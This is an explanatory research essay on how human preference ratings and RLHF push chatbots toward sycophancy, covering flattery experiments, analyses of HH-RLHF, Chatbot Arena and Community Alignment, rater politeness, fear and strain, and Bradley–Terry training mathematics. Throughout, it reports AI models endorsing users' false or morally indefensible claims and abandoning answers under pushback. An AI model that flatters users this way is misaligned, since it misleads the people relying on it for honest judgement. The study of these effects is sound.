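In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers had instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified.

Participants rated the replies that took their side as better in all three experiments, by an estimated 0.64, 0.90 and 0.46 points, or roughly 9 to 15%. They also trusted the flattering source more and were more willing to return to it. In the first experiment, a warm and chatty style had no significant effect on quality ratings, so participants apparently liked the agreement rather than the tone. In the second, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply. This raised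 its ratings, but participants rated the flattering reply higher whether or not they were told this.

Payment cannot explain the difference, because participants received a flat $2.50 for the first experiment and $4 for the chat, whatever ratings they gave, according to the preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Participants also did not seem to notice the flattery. They described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair" about as often as other participants described the disapproving one that way.

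The experiments had no neutral reply, so they cannot show whether people were rewarding flattery or punishing criticism. The researchers say they left one out because people often thought replies meant to be neutral were on their side. In the chat, the disapproving version also condemned people whatever they had done. The conflicts were ambiguous, and some participants were presumably in the right, so they had good reason to rate it lower. The first two experiments are more convincing on this point because the forum's verdict is an independent standard, though it reflects only the views of Reddit users.

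The flattering replies also led participants to rate themselves as more in the right, by about 62%, 43% and 25% in the three experiments. Someone who has become convinced that she was right will naturally think that a reply saying so is accurate. If a developer asked why she rated it highly, she could sincerely answer that it was correct. The flattery would then have distorted her rating by giving her what looks like a right-kind reason.

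### Agreement that the user deserves

Most requests to a chatbot don't involve a dispute, and users are often right. If a tenant says her lease requires sixty days' notice, and it does, an answer that agrees with her is correct. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore count agreement as sycophantic only when the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance.

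The data come from three collections of human comparisons. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers take the role of the user and pick the more helpful answer. Chatbot Arena is a public website where users vote between answers, usually from two different models. In Community Alignment, which was designed to study how people's values differ, annotators in five countries choose among four answers.

The researchers sampled up to 50,000 examples from each collection and kept the 41,783 in which the user made at least one claim. An AI grader, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, classified each claim as, for instance, valid, invalid or contested. It then scored every answer from 0 (strongly challenges the user) to 6 (explicitly endorses what the user said). The main measure is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

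| Collection | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Raters favoured agreement in all three collections, but only slightly in Community Alignment, and the commonest result everywhere was a tie. The gaps also depend on what the user had claimed:

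| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Raters' preference for agreement varies with the dataset and the user's claim, which a simple liking for agreement would not explain. In HH-RLHF, raters preferred agreeable answers much more strongly when a factual claim was valid than when a moral claim was invalid. In Community Alignment, they leaned slightly against answers that endorsed invalid moral claims. Raters who prefer an answer because it confirms something true have a right-kind reason, and they may account for a large part of the overall preference for agreeable answers.

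The researchers also counted answers that agreed with the user when they should not have. In Chatbot Arena, the preferred answer alone did this in 10.9% of comparisons, and the rejected answer alone did it in 8.8%. The difference was similar in HH-RLHF and almost zero in Community Alignment. Preferred answers were also less likely to challenge users needlessly, by 4.1 percentage points in Chatbot Arena. Some of the preference for agreeable answers is therefore a reasonable dislike of needless correction.

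The popular explanation better fits moral claims in Chatbot Arena. When users argued for something morally indefensible, the more agreeable answer won much more often than it lost. Raters also generally favoured agreement more strongly when the user's message showed little openness to disagreement. But when Chatbot Arena users made an invalid claim and invited criticism, the less agreeable answer won slightly more often, by 3.5 points. Perhaps people who ask for honesty reward it, at least when they have already admitted that they could be wrong.

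Community Alignment also showed a gap of +10.1 for invalid factual claims among its American annotators, although this figure rests on only 375 comparisons. The collections differ in their raters, instructions and topics, so the study cannot show which of these kept the overall gap small.

### How good ratings can teach a bad lesson

Even raters who approve of agreement only when it is warranted can produce data that favours agreement in general. Suppose a developer collects 100 comparisons, each between an answer that agrees with the user and one that disagrees. The user is right in 80 of them, and the raters choose correctly every time. If the reward model can detect agreement but cannot check the claims, it can learn only that agreement wins 80 times in 100. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that win rate corresponds to a score gap of about 1.4 in favour of agreement.

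A tenant tells the chatbot that her lease requires thirty days' notice when it requires sixty. The reward model gives the agreeing answer an 80% chance of being preferred, although none of the raters made a mistake or had a bad motive. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that data with many valid claims may cause this problem, but they did not train a model on the three collections to test this. A real reward model can check some claims, so its learned preference for agreement would usually be weaker than in this example. The preference might be nearly as strong when the user describes a private quarrel that nobody else can check.

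A developer cannot infer that raters enjoyed flattery just because the model is sycophantic. If users in the data were seldom wrong, the raters may have judged every response correctly and still mostly rewarded agreement.

### How far to trust the grader

All these gaps depend on an AI grader's judgement, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked against people. Three of the researchers labelled 299 answers as showing inappropriate agreement or not, and the grader matched the majority on 92% of them. In all 24 mismatches, the grader found inappropriate agreement and the majority did not. This check is slightly weakened because the three researchers discussed their disagreements with each other before settling on final labels. The grader also matched experts' labels on 92.9% of a further 99 answers.

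These checks covered a yes-or-no question, but the main gaps depend on which of two answers is more agreeable. To test that judgment, the team had Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro grade many of the same comparisons. Any two of the three graders agreed on the verdict (the first answer, the second or a tie) only 54% to 61% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.29 and 0.41.

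The overall result still holds, because the gap was positive in every collection with all three graders. It ranged from 7.1 to 10.6 points in HH-RLHF, from 8.6 to 10.2 in Chatbot Arena and from 1.5 to 3.4 in Community Alignment. The figures for particular kinds of claim are less certain because they come from the default grader, which was also used to identify which moral claims were invalid. The +23.4 in Chatbot Arena is therefore best read as a sign of a sizeable effect.

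The preference for agreement may also be somewhat stronger than the study reports, because a grader's random errors shrink the measured gaps, just as careless ratings shrink an answer's lead.

The method also misses some flattery. It includes only messages in which the user makes a claim, and the researchers say it does not extend to questions of taste or advice where there is no reference answer. If a user asks for a poem about a goldfish and the answer praises her lovely idea, she has made no claim for the grader to assess. The study is therefore a better test of whether raters like agreement than of whether they like compliments.

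Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) object more broadly, in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, that researchers measure sycophancy without evaluating how people perceive it. Comparing the grader with experts only partly answers this objection, since experts in sycophancy know what to look for. Ordinary users might label the same answers quite differently, given that participants called a flattering chatbot fair. The experts' view is probably more useful to a developer who wants to know whether an answer deserved approval, but it can't show whether a user felt flattered.

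### Agreement from other sources

Sycophancy may have sources other than ratings. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured it in 13 versions of open models, from before fine-tuning to release. They found two behaviours with different origins. One was dropping an answer when the user objects, which was largely absent before fine-tuning and present in every version after it. This is consistent with ratings being the cause, but fine-tuning also includes training on example answers, which involves no comparisons.

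AI judges can also reward agreement without any human rater. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 attractive values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that tended to make an AI judge favour sycophantic answers. They had Claude Opus write a scoring guide for each value and another for its opposite. The guide for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on scores from judges using these guides. Copies trained to show the values agreed inappropriately with 39.9% of test messages on average, against 36.9% for copies trained on the opposites. Because the researchers picked values likely to have this effect, the result shows only that it can happen. A second set of 20 values, picked at random, had effects in both directions.

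The same team found that a model can become more agreeable without further training. Across 14 models, placing a one-paragraph profile of the user before her message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The users were artificial and expressed their preferences more clearly than real people do, so the researchers think the effect is probably smaller in ordinary use.

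### Being flattered and watching someone else be flattered

When a tenant rates a summary of her own lease, any compliment in it is addressed to her. A contractor who rates the same summary a week later has less reason to be pleased by the compliment, but she might still choose the flattering summary because she thinks the tenant would like it, admires its kind tone, or shares a mistaken belief that it confirms.

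If the contractor's job is to judge how well the answer serves the tenant, the fact that she would like it can be a right-kind reason to approve it, though an answer can please her without serving her. If the contractor approves because they share the tenant's mistake, their reason is bad but of the right kind. Only the person complimented can approve of the answer because it made her feel clever.

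*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives two explanations of why raters might favour answers that endorse a user's false belief. Raters may like answers that seem supportive of the user, even if they do not share the belief themselves, or they may like answers that match their own beliefs, which the researchers call self-agreement. If self-agreement matters much, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. The researchers therefore conjecture that models become more sycophantic when trained on ratings from the people who wrote the prompts than when trained on ratings from others.

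Whether raters wrote the questions themselves could matter a great deal. Suppose that half of a chatbot's users think rent control works, half think it fails, and everyone prefers answers that agree with them. If users rate the answers to their own questions, the data contain as many votes for rent control as against it, but every vote is for the answer that agrees with the person who asked. A reward model can learn from this to favor agreement with the user, even though the raters have no political opinion in common. If randomly chosen strangers rated the same answers instead, half of them would disagree with the person who asked, and the answer that agreed with that person would win only half the time.

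Shapira and colleagues have not tested the conjecture, and other evidence is mixed. Raters favoured agreement with invalid moral claims by far the most in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own prompts, but over all claims the gap was larger in HH-RLHF. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' first two experiments gave higher ratings to replies that defended a post's author, even though they had not written the posts themselves. However, they had been asked to imagine being the author, and InstructGPT's raters had a milder version of this instruction for borderline cases. Imagining themselves as the user may give raters some of the bias that a stranger would avoid.

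A prompt's author both receives the compliment and holds the opinion, so comparing authors with strangers would not be enough to separate pleasure at the compliment from belief in the opinion. A developer could show the same pairs of answers to the author, to strangers who share the author's opinion and to strangers who do not. A difference between the two groups of strangers would suggest that raters prefer answers that match their own opinions. If authors favoured agreeable answers more than strangers with the same opinion did, the extra preference would come from being the person addressed, which is where flattery should have its effect.

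But the tenant knows what she wanted from the summary and whether she got it, which a stranger would have to guess. A developer that replaces users with independent raters to avoid flattery therefore loses some of the best evidence about whether an answer helped.

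## Politeness, fear and group pressure

A rater may approve of an answer, or say that she does, because she wants to please someone or is afraid of annoying them, whether that is the chatbot itself, the researcher who set the task, a colleague or a manager. Politeness and fear mostly change what she is willing to report, whereas flattery changes how she feels about the answer. Much of the evidence comes from psychology laboratories and online markets, and not all of it carries over to rating AI outputs.

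### Politeness to a chatbot

Marking down a chatbot's cheerful poem can feel rude even to someone who knows the chatbot will not mind. Clifford Nass, Youngme Moon and Paul Carney published research on this kind of politeness in 1999. Participants read 20 facts about American culture on a computer and then took a 12-question test. The computer showed every participant a score of eight correct answers, along with praise for its own teaching. Participants then rated the session on 21 adjectives, such as "competent" and "friendly", some on the same computer and others on an identical one in another room.

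People who answered on the same computer gave an average score of 5.6, while those who had moved to the other one gave 4.5. Participants insisted they had not been polite. Nass thought the response was automatic, because human brains evolved in a world where only living creatures behaved socially. If so, the politeness should not fade as people get used to computers.

The study had only ten people in each group. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated it with 132 people, following the original script, and both groups gave an average of 5.7. ("CASA" stands for "computers are social actors".) She suggests that people were polite to computers only while responsive computers were a novelty. *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect* supports this, reporting a politeness effect among people aged 43 to 51 but none among those aged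 18 to 29. Heyselaar also suggests that her participants may have been polite on both machines, because people now assume that computers are connected.

The politeness effect has not reliably reappeared with humanlike technology. Leichtmann and Nitsch had 107 students talk briefly with a humanoid robot and then give their ratings of it to the same robot, to a different robot or on a tablet. FORRT's *Are People Polite to Computers?*, an entry in a database of replication attempts, records this study as a failed replication.

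Chatbots may be different, because they hold a conversation. Tsekouras, Gutt and Heimbach (2020), in *The Rise of Robo-Reviews*, ran four studies with 1,012 respondents and found that people who gave their reviews to a chatbot wrote shorter and more favourable ones. In later experiments by the same team, which Rotterdam School of Management (2024) summarises, participants reviewed a short film and students evaluated a university course, through a chatbot or on an ordinary form. Ratings were again higher through the chatbot. The researchers think this was because people enjoyed the chat, and that a very humanlike chatbot raised ratings further because it felt like a person. Only the second explanation involves anything like politeness, since enjoying the chat is closer to being in a good mood.

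Goeken, Tsekouras and colleagues report in *The Rise of Robo-Reviews* that the effect is stronger when the product is objectively poor. They suggest that dissatisfied people feel more pressure to soften their verdict to avoid disagreeing with whoever is asking. Suppose people would otherwise rate a good answer 8 out of 10 and a bad one 4, and politeness adds 0.2 points to the first score and 1.2 to the second. The gap shrinks from 4 points to 3. The better answer still scores higher, but the ratings understate how much better it is.

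In these studies, the chatbot collected opinions about a film or a course, not about itself. Users who rate a chatbot's answer usually click a button beside it, without the chatbot asking them to. This probably weakens the pressure, although they are still judging something they have just been talking to.

When a rater compares two answers from the same chatbot, politeness toward the chatbot gives her no reason to pick either, though it could still affect her choice if one answer sounds more human or more apologetic. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings each concern a single answer, so politeness can raise them directly. Users who would feel rude clicking thumbs-down may also not click at all, in which case the ratings of bad answers come disproportionately from people who don't mind being blunt.

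Paid raters are probably less polite than users. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,684 people in which politeness towards an AI declined over a session, and faster than politeness towards a person. Humanlike avatars slowed the decline. The experiment measured how people worded their messages, not how they rated anything, but a rater making her two-hundredth comparison of the day is unlikely to worry much about offending the chatbot.

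### Giving researchers what they hope for

A rater who doesn't care about the chatbot's feelings may still want to help the people running the project. In 1962 the psychiatrist Martin Orne showed how far this willingness can go. He gave participants a stack of about 2,000 sheets of additions, took away their watches and told them to keep working until he came back. They went on for hours. He then told them to tear up each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces before starting the next, and they kept going. Many assumed the task had some purpose, such as testing their endurance.

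Orne asked some acquaintances to do him a favour and asked other people to take part in an experiment. He then told those who agreed to do five push-ups. The first group typically asked why, while the second asked where. He argued that participants look for cues about what the researcher hopes to find and try to be good participants by supplying it. He called these cues demand characteristics.

Rating projects are full of such cues. Raters read guidelines with worked examples, and InstructGPT's raters could ask the researchers questions in a chat room. A rater who notices that the preferred answer in every example is short may start choosing short answers, though nobody has told her to. This is a problem only if the designers want her independent opinion.

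Orne's experiments showed that people will do pointless work for a researcher, but they didn't measure how much this wish to help distorts an ordinary answer. In 2018 the economists Jonathan de Quidt, Johannes Haushofer and Christopher Roth published a way to measure that. They deliberately revealed the result they hoped for, telling one group of participants that they expected people to do more of something, such as give money to a stranger, and another group that they expected people to do less. If an explicit hint influences participants at least as much as their own guesses about what the researchers want, their undistorted behaviour lies somewhere between that of the two groups.

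A developer could tell some raters that it expects people to prefer short summaries and tell others that it expects them to prefer long ones. If 53% of the first group and 47% of the second prefer the short summary, the share among raters given no hint should be between 47% and 53%. The developer would not need to know what any particular rater had guessed about its expectations.

Across 11 standard tasks, the two groups differed by an average of 0.13 standard deviations, which the economists considered modest. When they instead told participants that doing more, or less, would be doing the economists a favour, the difference was about 0.6 standard deviations. For a choice between two equally good answers, these differences would correspond to gaps of about 6.5 and 30 percentage points. If the hints worked equally in both directions, the smaller effect would move the split from 50–50 to at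 most about 53–47. The larger would move it to 65–35, a score gap of about 0.6 under the Bradley–Terry formula.

The smaller figure is reassuring about raters who merely guess what a developer wants. But participants in a one-off study have little reason to care what the researchers think of them, while a rater who works on the same project for months and hopes to be kept on has more. Even a small effect would bias raters in the same direction, because everyone on the project reads the same guidelines and is likely to make the same guess.

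### Fear of retaliation

People also soften their ratings when the person they are rating can retaliate. On eBay, buyers and sellers used to rate each other after a sale, and whoever rated second could see the first rating. A buyer who complained about a late parcel risked a bad rating in return, which could make other sellers reluctant to deal with her. *Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2013) found that the two sides' ratings tended to match and that sellers often gave a buyer a bad rating after receiving one from her.

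Fear biases feedback because it mainly silences people with complaints. Suppose that 80 of 100 buyers are satisfied and say so, while 16 of the 20 dissatisfied buyers decide that complaining isn't worth the risk. All 84 ratings are sincere, but 95% of them are positive, even though only 80% of buyers were satisfied.

eBay changed its rules in two steps. In 2007 it let buyers rate sellers separately on details such as the accuracy of the description and the delivery time, and showed sellers only the averages, so they couldn't tell who had marked them down. In 2008 it stopped sellers from leaving negative ratings for buyers at all. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels tested two remedies in laboratory markets. One kept both ratings hidden until both sides had submitted them. The other added a one-sided rating by the buyer, like eBay's. Ratings became more informative under both, and buyers and sellers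 traded more efficiently.

The comparison with eBay is inexact because a chatbot does not mark its raters. But the people who check a rater's work do, and they may also hold the opinion she would have to contradict. If a team leader has approved an answer and then reviews its ratings, a rater who marks it down risks a bad mark in return, much like the eBay buyer with the late parcel. She would have less to fear if the team leader saw only the combined ratings.

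Orne's participants wanted to help, so they might have adopted the researcher's view as their own, whereas eBay's buyers knew the parcel was late but were afraid to say so. Hiding who gave a rating should therefore help much more with fear than with eagerness to please.

### Raters who fear for their jobs

Some of the most detailed accounts of how much professional raters have to fear concern GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary that supplies Google with people to rate and rewrite its AI products' answers. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025), an article in *The Nation*, reports that GlobalLogic employed about 1,400 raters on this contract. Pay started at $16 an hour, or $20 for "super raters", who usually have postgraduate degrees.

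Hundreds of these workers lost their jobs in the first months of 2025. Rachael Sawyer, a rater who trained Google's AI to filter out hateful and violent material, described a "culture of fear" in which people learned they had been dismissed when their logins stopped working on a Monday morning. Ricardo Levario, who was organising a union, sent a complaint to Hitachi. GlobalLogic's head of human resources replied at 8:59 on a Monday, and Levario had lost his job by one o'clock. The company fired another organiser, Michael Bailey, after he shared a recording of his disciplinary meeting in a private chat for union members. The news agency AFP later reported that GlobalLogic had fired almost 250 people in September, after several had complained about pay.

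Google told *The Nation* that the raters are "employees of Hitachi, not Alphabet" (Google's parent company), and that Hitachi is responsible for their working conditions. GlobalLogic declined to comment.

These are accounts of insecurity, mostly from people in dispute with the company. None of the raters told Fraizer that they had changed a rating out of fear, and the dismissals in the article followed complaints about pay and conditions, not unpopular ratings. Workers who see colleagues dismissed for speaking up may well become less willing to disagree about other things, including ratings, but the reporting cannot show that this happened.

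Fraizer's article reports that GlobalLogic expected its content moderators to be 97% accurate but no longer allowed them to ask one another too many questions. It doesn't explain how the company measured accuracy. A 97% target may be sensible for recognising forbidden material, where a written policy settles most cases. It would be strange for comparing summaries, since OpenAI's researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time on that task. A rater who needed the job and had to match a checker's choice 97% of the time would do best to learn what the checker prefers. Her incentive would be like that of a rater with a bonus for agreeing, except that she would be trying to keep her wage.

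### Settling disagreements together

The obvious alternative to forbidding questions is to let raters discuss difficult cases, but discussion also puts pressure on them. After OpenAI's researchers talked over the comparisons together, their agreement rose to about 95%. Some may have pointed out faults that others had missed, in which case the later ratings were better evidence than the earlier ones. Or some may have given in to the others. Agreement would rise in both cases, so we can't tell from the rate alone which happened.

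In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch used a question with an obvious answer to distinguish hiding one's view from changing it. He asked people in a group to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. All but one of them were working for him, and on some rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. The remaining person went along with them on about a third of those rounds, although people judging alone hardly ever made a mistake. Conformity dropped sharply when participants could write their answers privately, which indicates that many had been hiding their view, though a few said afterwards that they had come to doubt their own eyes.

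Most raters work alone at a screen, which protects them from group pressure except in meetings and chat rooms. When they do confer, the question seldom has an obvious answer. A rater who gives in to her colleagues about a poem may sincerely conclude, perhaps correctly, that they have better taste, whereas she would know she was giving in if the question were the length of a line. The safest course for the developer is to record each rater's choice both before and after any discussion.

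### Does strain shift ratings?

The pressures described so far come from people whose reactions the rater can foresee. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that working conditions could also affect ratings, even when the rater has no one in mind. Their hypothesis is that raters under sustained psychological strain come to prefer answers that acknowledge feelings immediately, validate them unconditionally, mirror the user's emotion and delay practical help. They make predictions based on this hypothesis, but nobody has measured the effect, and they acknowledge having no direct evidence of it among preference raters.

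Content moderators and people who label harmful text have reported repeated exposure to violence and abuse, high workloads and little support. The same agencies may move workers between that labelling and comparing answers, so strain from one job could carry over to the other. Comparing answers can also be distressing in itself if the user's message is about self-harm or abuse. Psychologists have found that people use their own feelings as information when they judge things, but whether strain or distress leads raters to prefer validating answers still needs testing.

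Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate what such a shift would do. If a fraction f of ratings come from strained raters, and strain raises the chance of choosing the validating answer by δ, the overall share choosing it becomes

p₀ + fδ

where p₀ is the share without strain. If strained raters supply a fifth of the ratings and are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating answer, a 50% share becomes 53%, and the score gap grows by about 0.12. More ratings from the same workforce would not remove this. They chose these figures for illustration, and the real ones could be zero.

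Raters who share an office, a schedule and a supply of upsetting material may also shift their ratings in the same direction. Suppose 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and ratings within a group have a correlation of 0.1. By a standard formula from survey statistics, their 1,000 ratings then count for about as much as 48 independent ones. This correlation makes the size of the shift much harder to estimate, though it does not make the shift larger. Because raters may shift together, high agreement within a group is no sign that the group is unaffected.

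They make five predictions:

- Raters' preference for unconditional validation grows with the amount of disturbing material they have seen.
- Models trained on their ratings show the pattern mainly when users are grieving, lonely or traumatised, and hardly at all on neutral questions.
- Models trained with different raters under different conditions differ most on those distressing topics.
- When a user is in distress, affected models offer more validation relative to practical help.
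- When a message might call for a refusal on safety grounds, such as one that mentions suicide, affected models are more likely to offer support.

Only the first prediction is about raters, and testing it would require records that companies keep private. The others are about models, and a company that simply wanted a comforting chatbot might produce the same pattern. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk accept this. Their planned pilot study would compare three training stages of an open model, Tülu 3 8B, on 200 prompts to check whether they can measure the pattern reliably. GPT-4o judged the new comparisons used to train that model, so the pilot could not show how strain affects human raters.

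Strain would be a cause of a rater's approval rather than a reason for it, much like a bad mood, but it would last for months and affect her whole team. It may not always make her a worse judge. Someone who has spent weeks reading about abuse may know better than a rested colleague what a frightened person wants to hear, or she may want comfort herself and overrate comforting answers. To find out which, a developer would need some standard other than the ratings, such as clinicians' judgement or what happened to the users who received each kind of answer.

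## How wrong-kind ratings change a trained model

When a developer trains a model on contaminated ratings, some of the raters' motives barely affect the model, and others affect it much more than you would expect from the ratings. The effect depends mostly on whether the motive pushes raters towards one kind of answer, and on how strongly the developer trains on the scores.

### Adding a motive to the formula

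Suppose a tenant tells a chatbot about a quarrel with her flatmate and asks whether she was in the right. She was mostly in the wrong. One possible answer gently tells her so, and another takes her side.

The Bradley–Terry formula also works in reverse. The gap between two answers' scores equals the log-odds of a rater's choice, which is the natural logarithm of the chance of picking A divided by the chance of picking B. Log-odds of 0 mean an even split, and log-odds of 0.4 mean roughly 60–40. If raters respond both to merit and to some pleasing feature of the answers, the log-odds have two parts:

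log-odds of choosing A over B = [m(A) − m(B)] + b × [f(A) − f(B)]

Here m is an answer's merit, f is how much of the pleasing feature it has, and b is the strength of the bias towards that feature. For flattery, f could be 1 if the answer takes the user's side and 0 if it doesn't. If raters get a bonus for agreeing with the majority, f could be 1 for the answer they expect the majority to pick. *BA-DPO* (2026), which adapts a common training method to biased raters, models votes in much the same way but gives each rater a separate b.

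Suppose the correcting answer scores 0.4 higher on merit than the agreeing one. Raters who respond only to merit choose the correcting answer 60% of the time. If raters share a motive that adds 1.0 to the agreeing answer, that answer leads by 0.6, and they choose it 65% of the time.

The reward model learns only the total, a lead of 0.6 for the agreeing answer.

### Careless raters and biased raters

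Now suppose nobody has the motive, but 30% of raters flip coins. The share choosing the correcting answer falls from 60% to 57%, and that answer's lead in score shrinks from 0.40 to 0.28. Even if 90% of raters flipped coins, it would still lead by about 0.04, which a developer with enough ratings could detect.

Experiments with real preference data show the same gradual loss. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on the HelpSteer2 dataset after replacing some of the ratings with random ones, then measured accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. Accuracy fell from 84% to 80% with a quarter of the ratings replaced, to 76% with half and to 72% with three quarters. It came close to chance, at 53%, only when every rating was random. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports a simulation in which the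 same scaling trend appeared after random noise flipped 33.6% of 300,000 labels. It suggests that noisy ratings need more data before the noise averages out.

Afsharrad and colleagues also tested what they call systematic noise, making each affected rating one step stronger or weaker. This had little effect, even when they changed every rating. But they chose each direction at random, so despite the name, the changes didn't consistently favour one kind of answer. We can therefore learn little from this test about the effect of a shared motive.

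A motive can reverse the ranking even if only some raters share it. In the tenant's case, unbiased raters choose the answer that agrees with the tenant 40% of the time and biased raters choose it 65% of the time, so the result depends on the mix of raters the developer has hired. The table shows the outcome for several pools of raters. Its last column shows how often the model takes the tenant's side after training, calculated as explained below.

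| Pool of raters | Choose the agreeing answer | Its lead in score | Model agrees after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All unbiased | 40% | −0.40 | 31% |
| 30% flip coins, the rest unbiased | 43% | −0.28 | 36% |
| 20% biased, the rest unbiased | 45% | −0.20 | 40% |
| 40% biased, the rest unbiased | 50% | 0.00 | 50% |
| 60% biased, the rest unbiased | 55% | +0.19 | 59% |
| All biased | 65% | +0.60 | 77% |

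The ranking reverses when about 40% of the raters are biased. Raters who choose at random cannot reverse it themselves, but they dilute the unbiased votes, so fewer biased raters are needed. If 30% of the pool chooses at random, the ranking reverses when about 28% of the whole pool is biased.

With more than two answers, the pooled scores also depend on how widely raters accept each answer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that when raters disagree, the reward model roughly ranks answers by their average chance of being preferred to a randomly chosen alternative. This favors answers that most people find acceptable over answers that a few people strongly support, so a compliment that mildly pleases everyone could do well.

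### How training enlarges a small lead

The last column of the table comes from the third step of RLHF, in which the developer trains the language model on the scores but penalises it for drifting too far from where it started. In the ideal case, the best trade-off between score and penalty is

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

where β measures the strength of training. A weak penalty means a high β. The symbol ∝ means that the probabilities have to be rescaled to add up to 1.

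Suppose the model starts out giving the tenant each answer half the time. Training at β = 1 would make it take her side 65% of the time, as often as the biased raters chose that answer. Training at β = 2 would square those odds, from about 1.8:1 to about 3.3:1, so the model would take her side 77% of the time. With clean ratings and β = 2, it would take her side 31% of the time.

Strong training can make a weak bias affect a model as much as a stronger one. The strain that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk imagined in raters would give a validating answer a lead of only 0.12. At β = 2, the trained model would give that answer 56% of the time. At β = 10, the figure would be 77%, the same as with the much stronger bias in the tenant's case.

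Shapira and colleagues proved a general version of this result, which holds for any behaviour that one can measure in an answer. Let g be 1 if an answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not, and let r be the answer's score. Then

change in how often the behaviour occurs = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / E[e^(βr)]

The covariance in the numerator is positive when answers that show the behaviour tend to have higher values of e^(βr). The denominator is the average of e^(βr). Both are calculated over the model's answers before training. In the tenant's case, the covariance is about 0.58 and the average about 2.16, so agreement rises by 0.27, from 50% to 77%. If agreeing answers tend to score lower, the covariance is negative and training makes them rarer.

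Training can therefore do little to change how often a model shows a behaviour that it almost never or almost always shows already. If the model had started out taking the tenant's side only 1% of the time, the same scores and the same β would raise this to about 3%. Shapira and colleagues point out that this largely protects a model that is confident of its own knowledge, whatever the user thinks. Tripling the frequency of a rare but dangerous answer could still matter.

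Some developers use the reward model without further training, through a method called best-of-N, in which the language model writes several answers and the one with the highest score is kept. Only the order of the scores matters. Suppose the tenant's chatbot drafts four answers, each equally likely to agree with her or correct her. If agreeing drafts always score higher, even by a hundredth of a point, the chatbot takes her side 15 times in 16. Raters who flip coins would therefore do no harm here as long as the correcting answer still scored higher. A pool of raters just biased enough to put the agreeing answer ahead would do nearly as much harm as a completely biased one.

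### Which comparisons set the direction

Shapira and colleagues then trace the scores back to the raters. When training is gentle, agreement becomes more common if agreeing answers have a higher average score than correcting ones. They prove that agreeing answers score higher exactly when the average log-odds favour agreement across comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. No number of comparisons between two agreeing answers can settle whether agreement scores above correction.

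Agreeing answers can win most of these comparisons and still become rarer in training, because a few heavy losses can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers win 60% of their comparisons with correcting answers, while the other 10% are so fawning that they win only 2%. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average score is slightly lower than that of correcting answers. Very gentle training would make agreement a little rarer. At β = 2, however, the fawning answers would almost disappear and the milder ones would become more common, so agreement would rise from 50% to 67%. Shapira and colleagues note that, for this kind of reason, whether a behavior increases or decreases can depend on the strength of training. A short trial run may therefore not predict the result of a longer one.

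These proofs assume unlimited data and perfect training. The exact link between raters' choices and average scores also requires that the Bradley–Terry formula can reproduce those choices. When it can't, the proofs guarantee that a bias favours agreement only when the bias is large compared with the reward model's average error. The researchers also construct a case where average log-odds favour agreement but the fitted scores favour correction.

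It is harder to say how large the bias is in practice. In the comparisons that Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied, excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% in Community Alignment. Those rates correspond to gaps of about 0.36 and 0.10, smaller than the 0.6 in the tenant's case. Much of the agreeable answers' lead was probably deserved, since users were often right.

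In the same researchers' training runs with AI judges, a small bias grew as training continued. After 10 steps, models trained to show values such as supportiveness agreed inappropriately 0.3 percentage points more often than models trained to show the opposite values. The difference was 1.1 points after 250 steps, 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000. This growth fits the theory, but the result covers only values picked to have this effect.

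### Reward models that favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested three public reward models trained on human comparisons, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and suggests that it can. For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to correct the user. Each reward model gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions.

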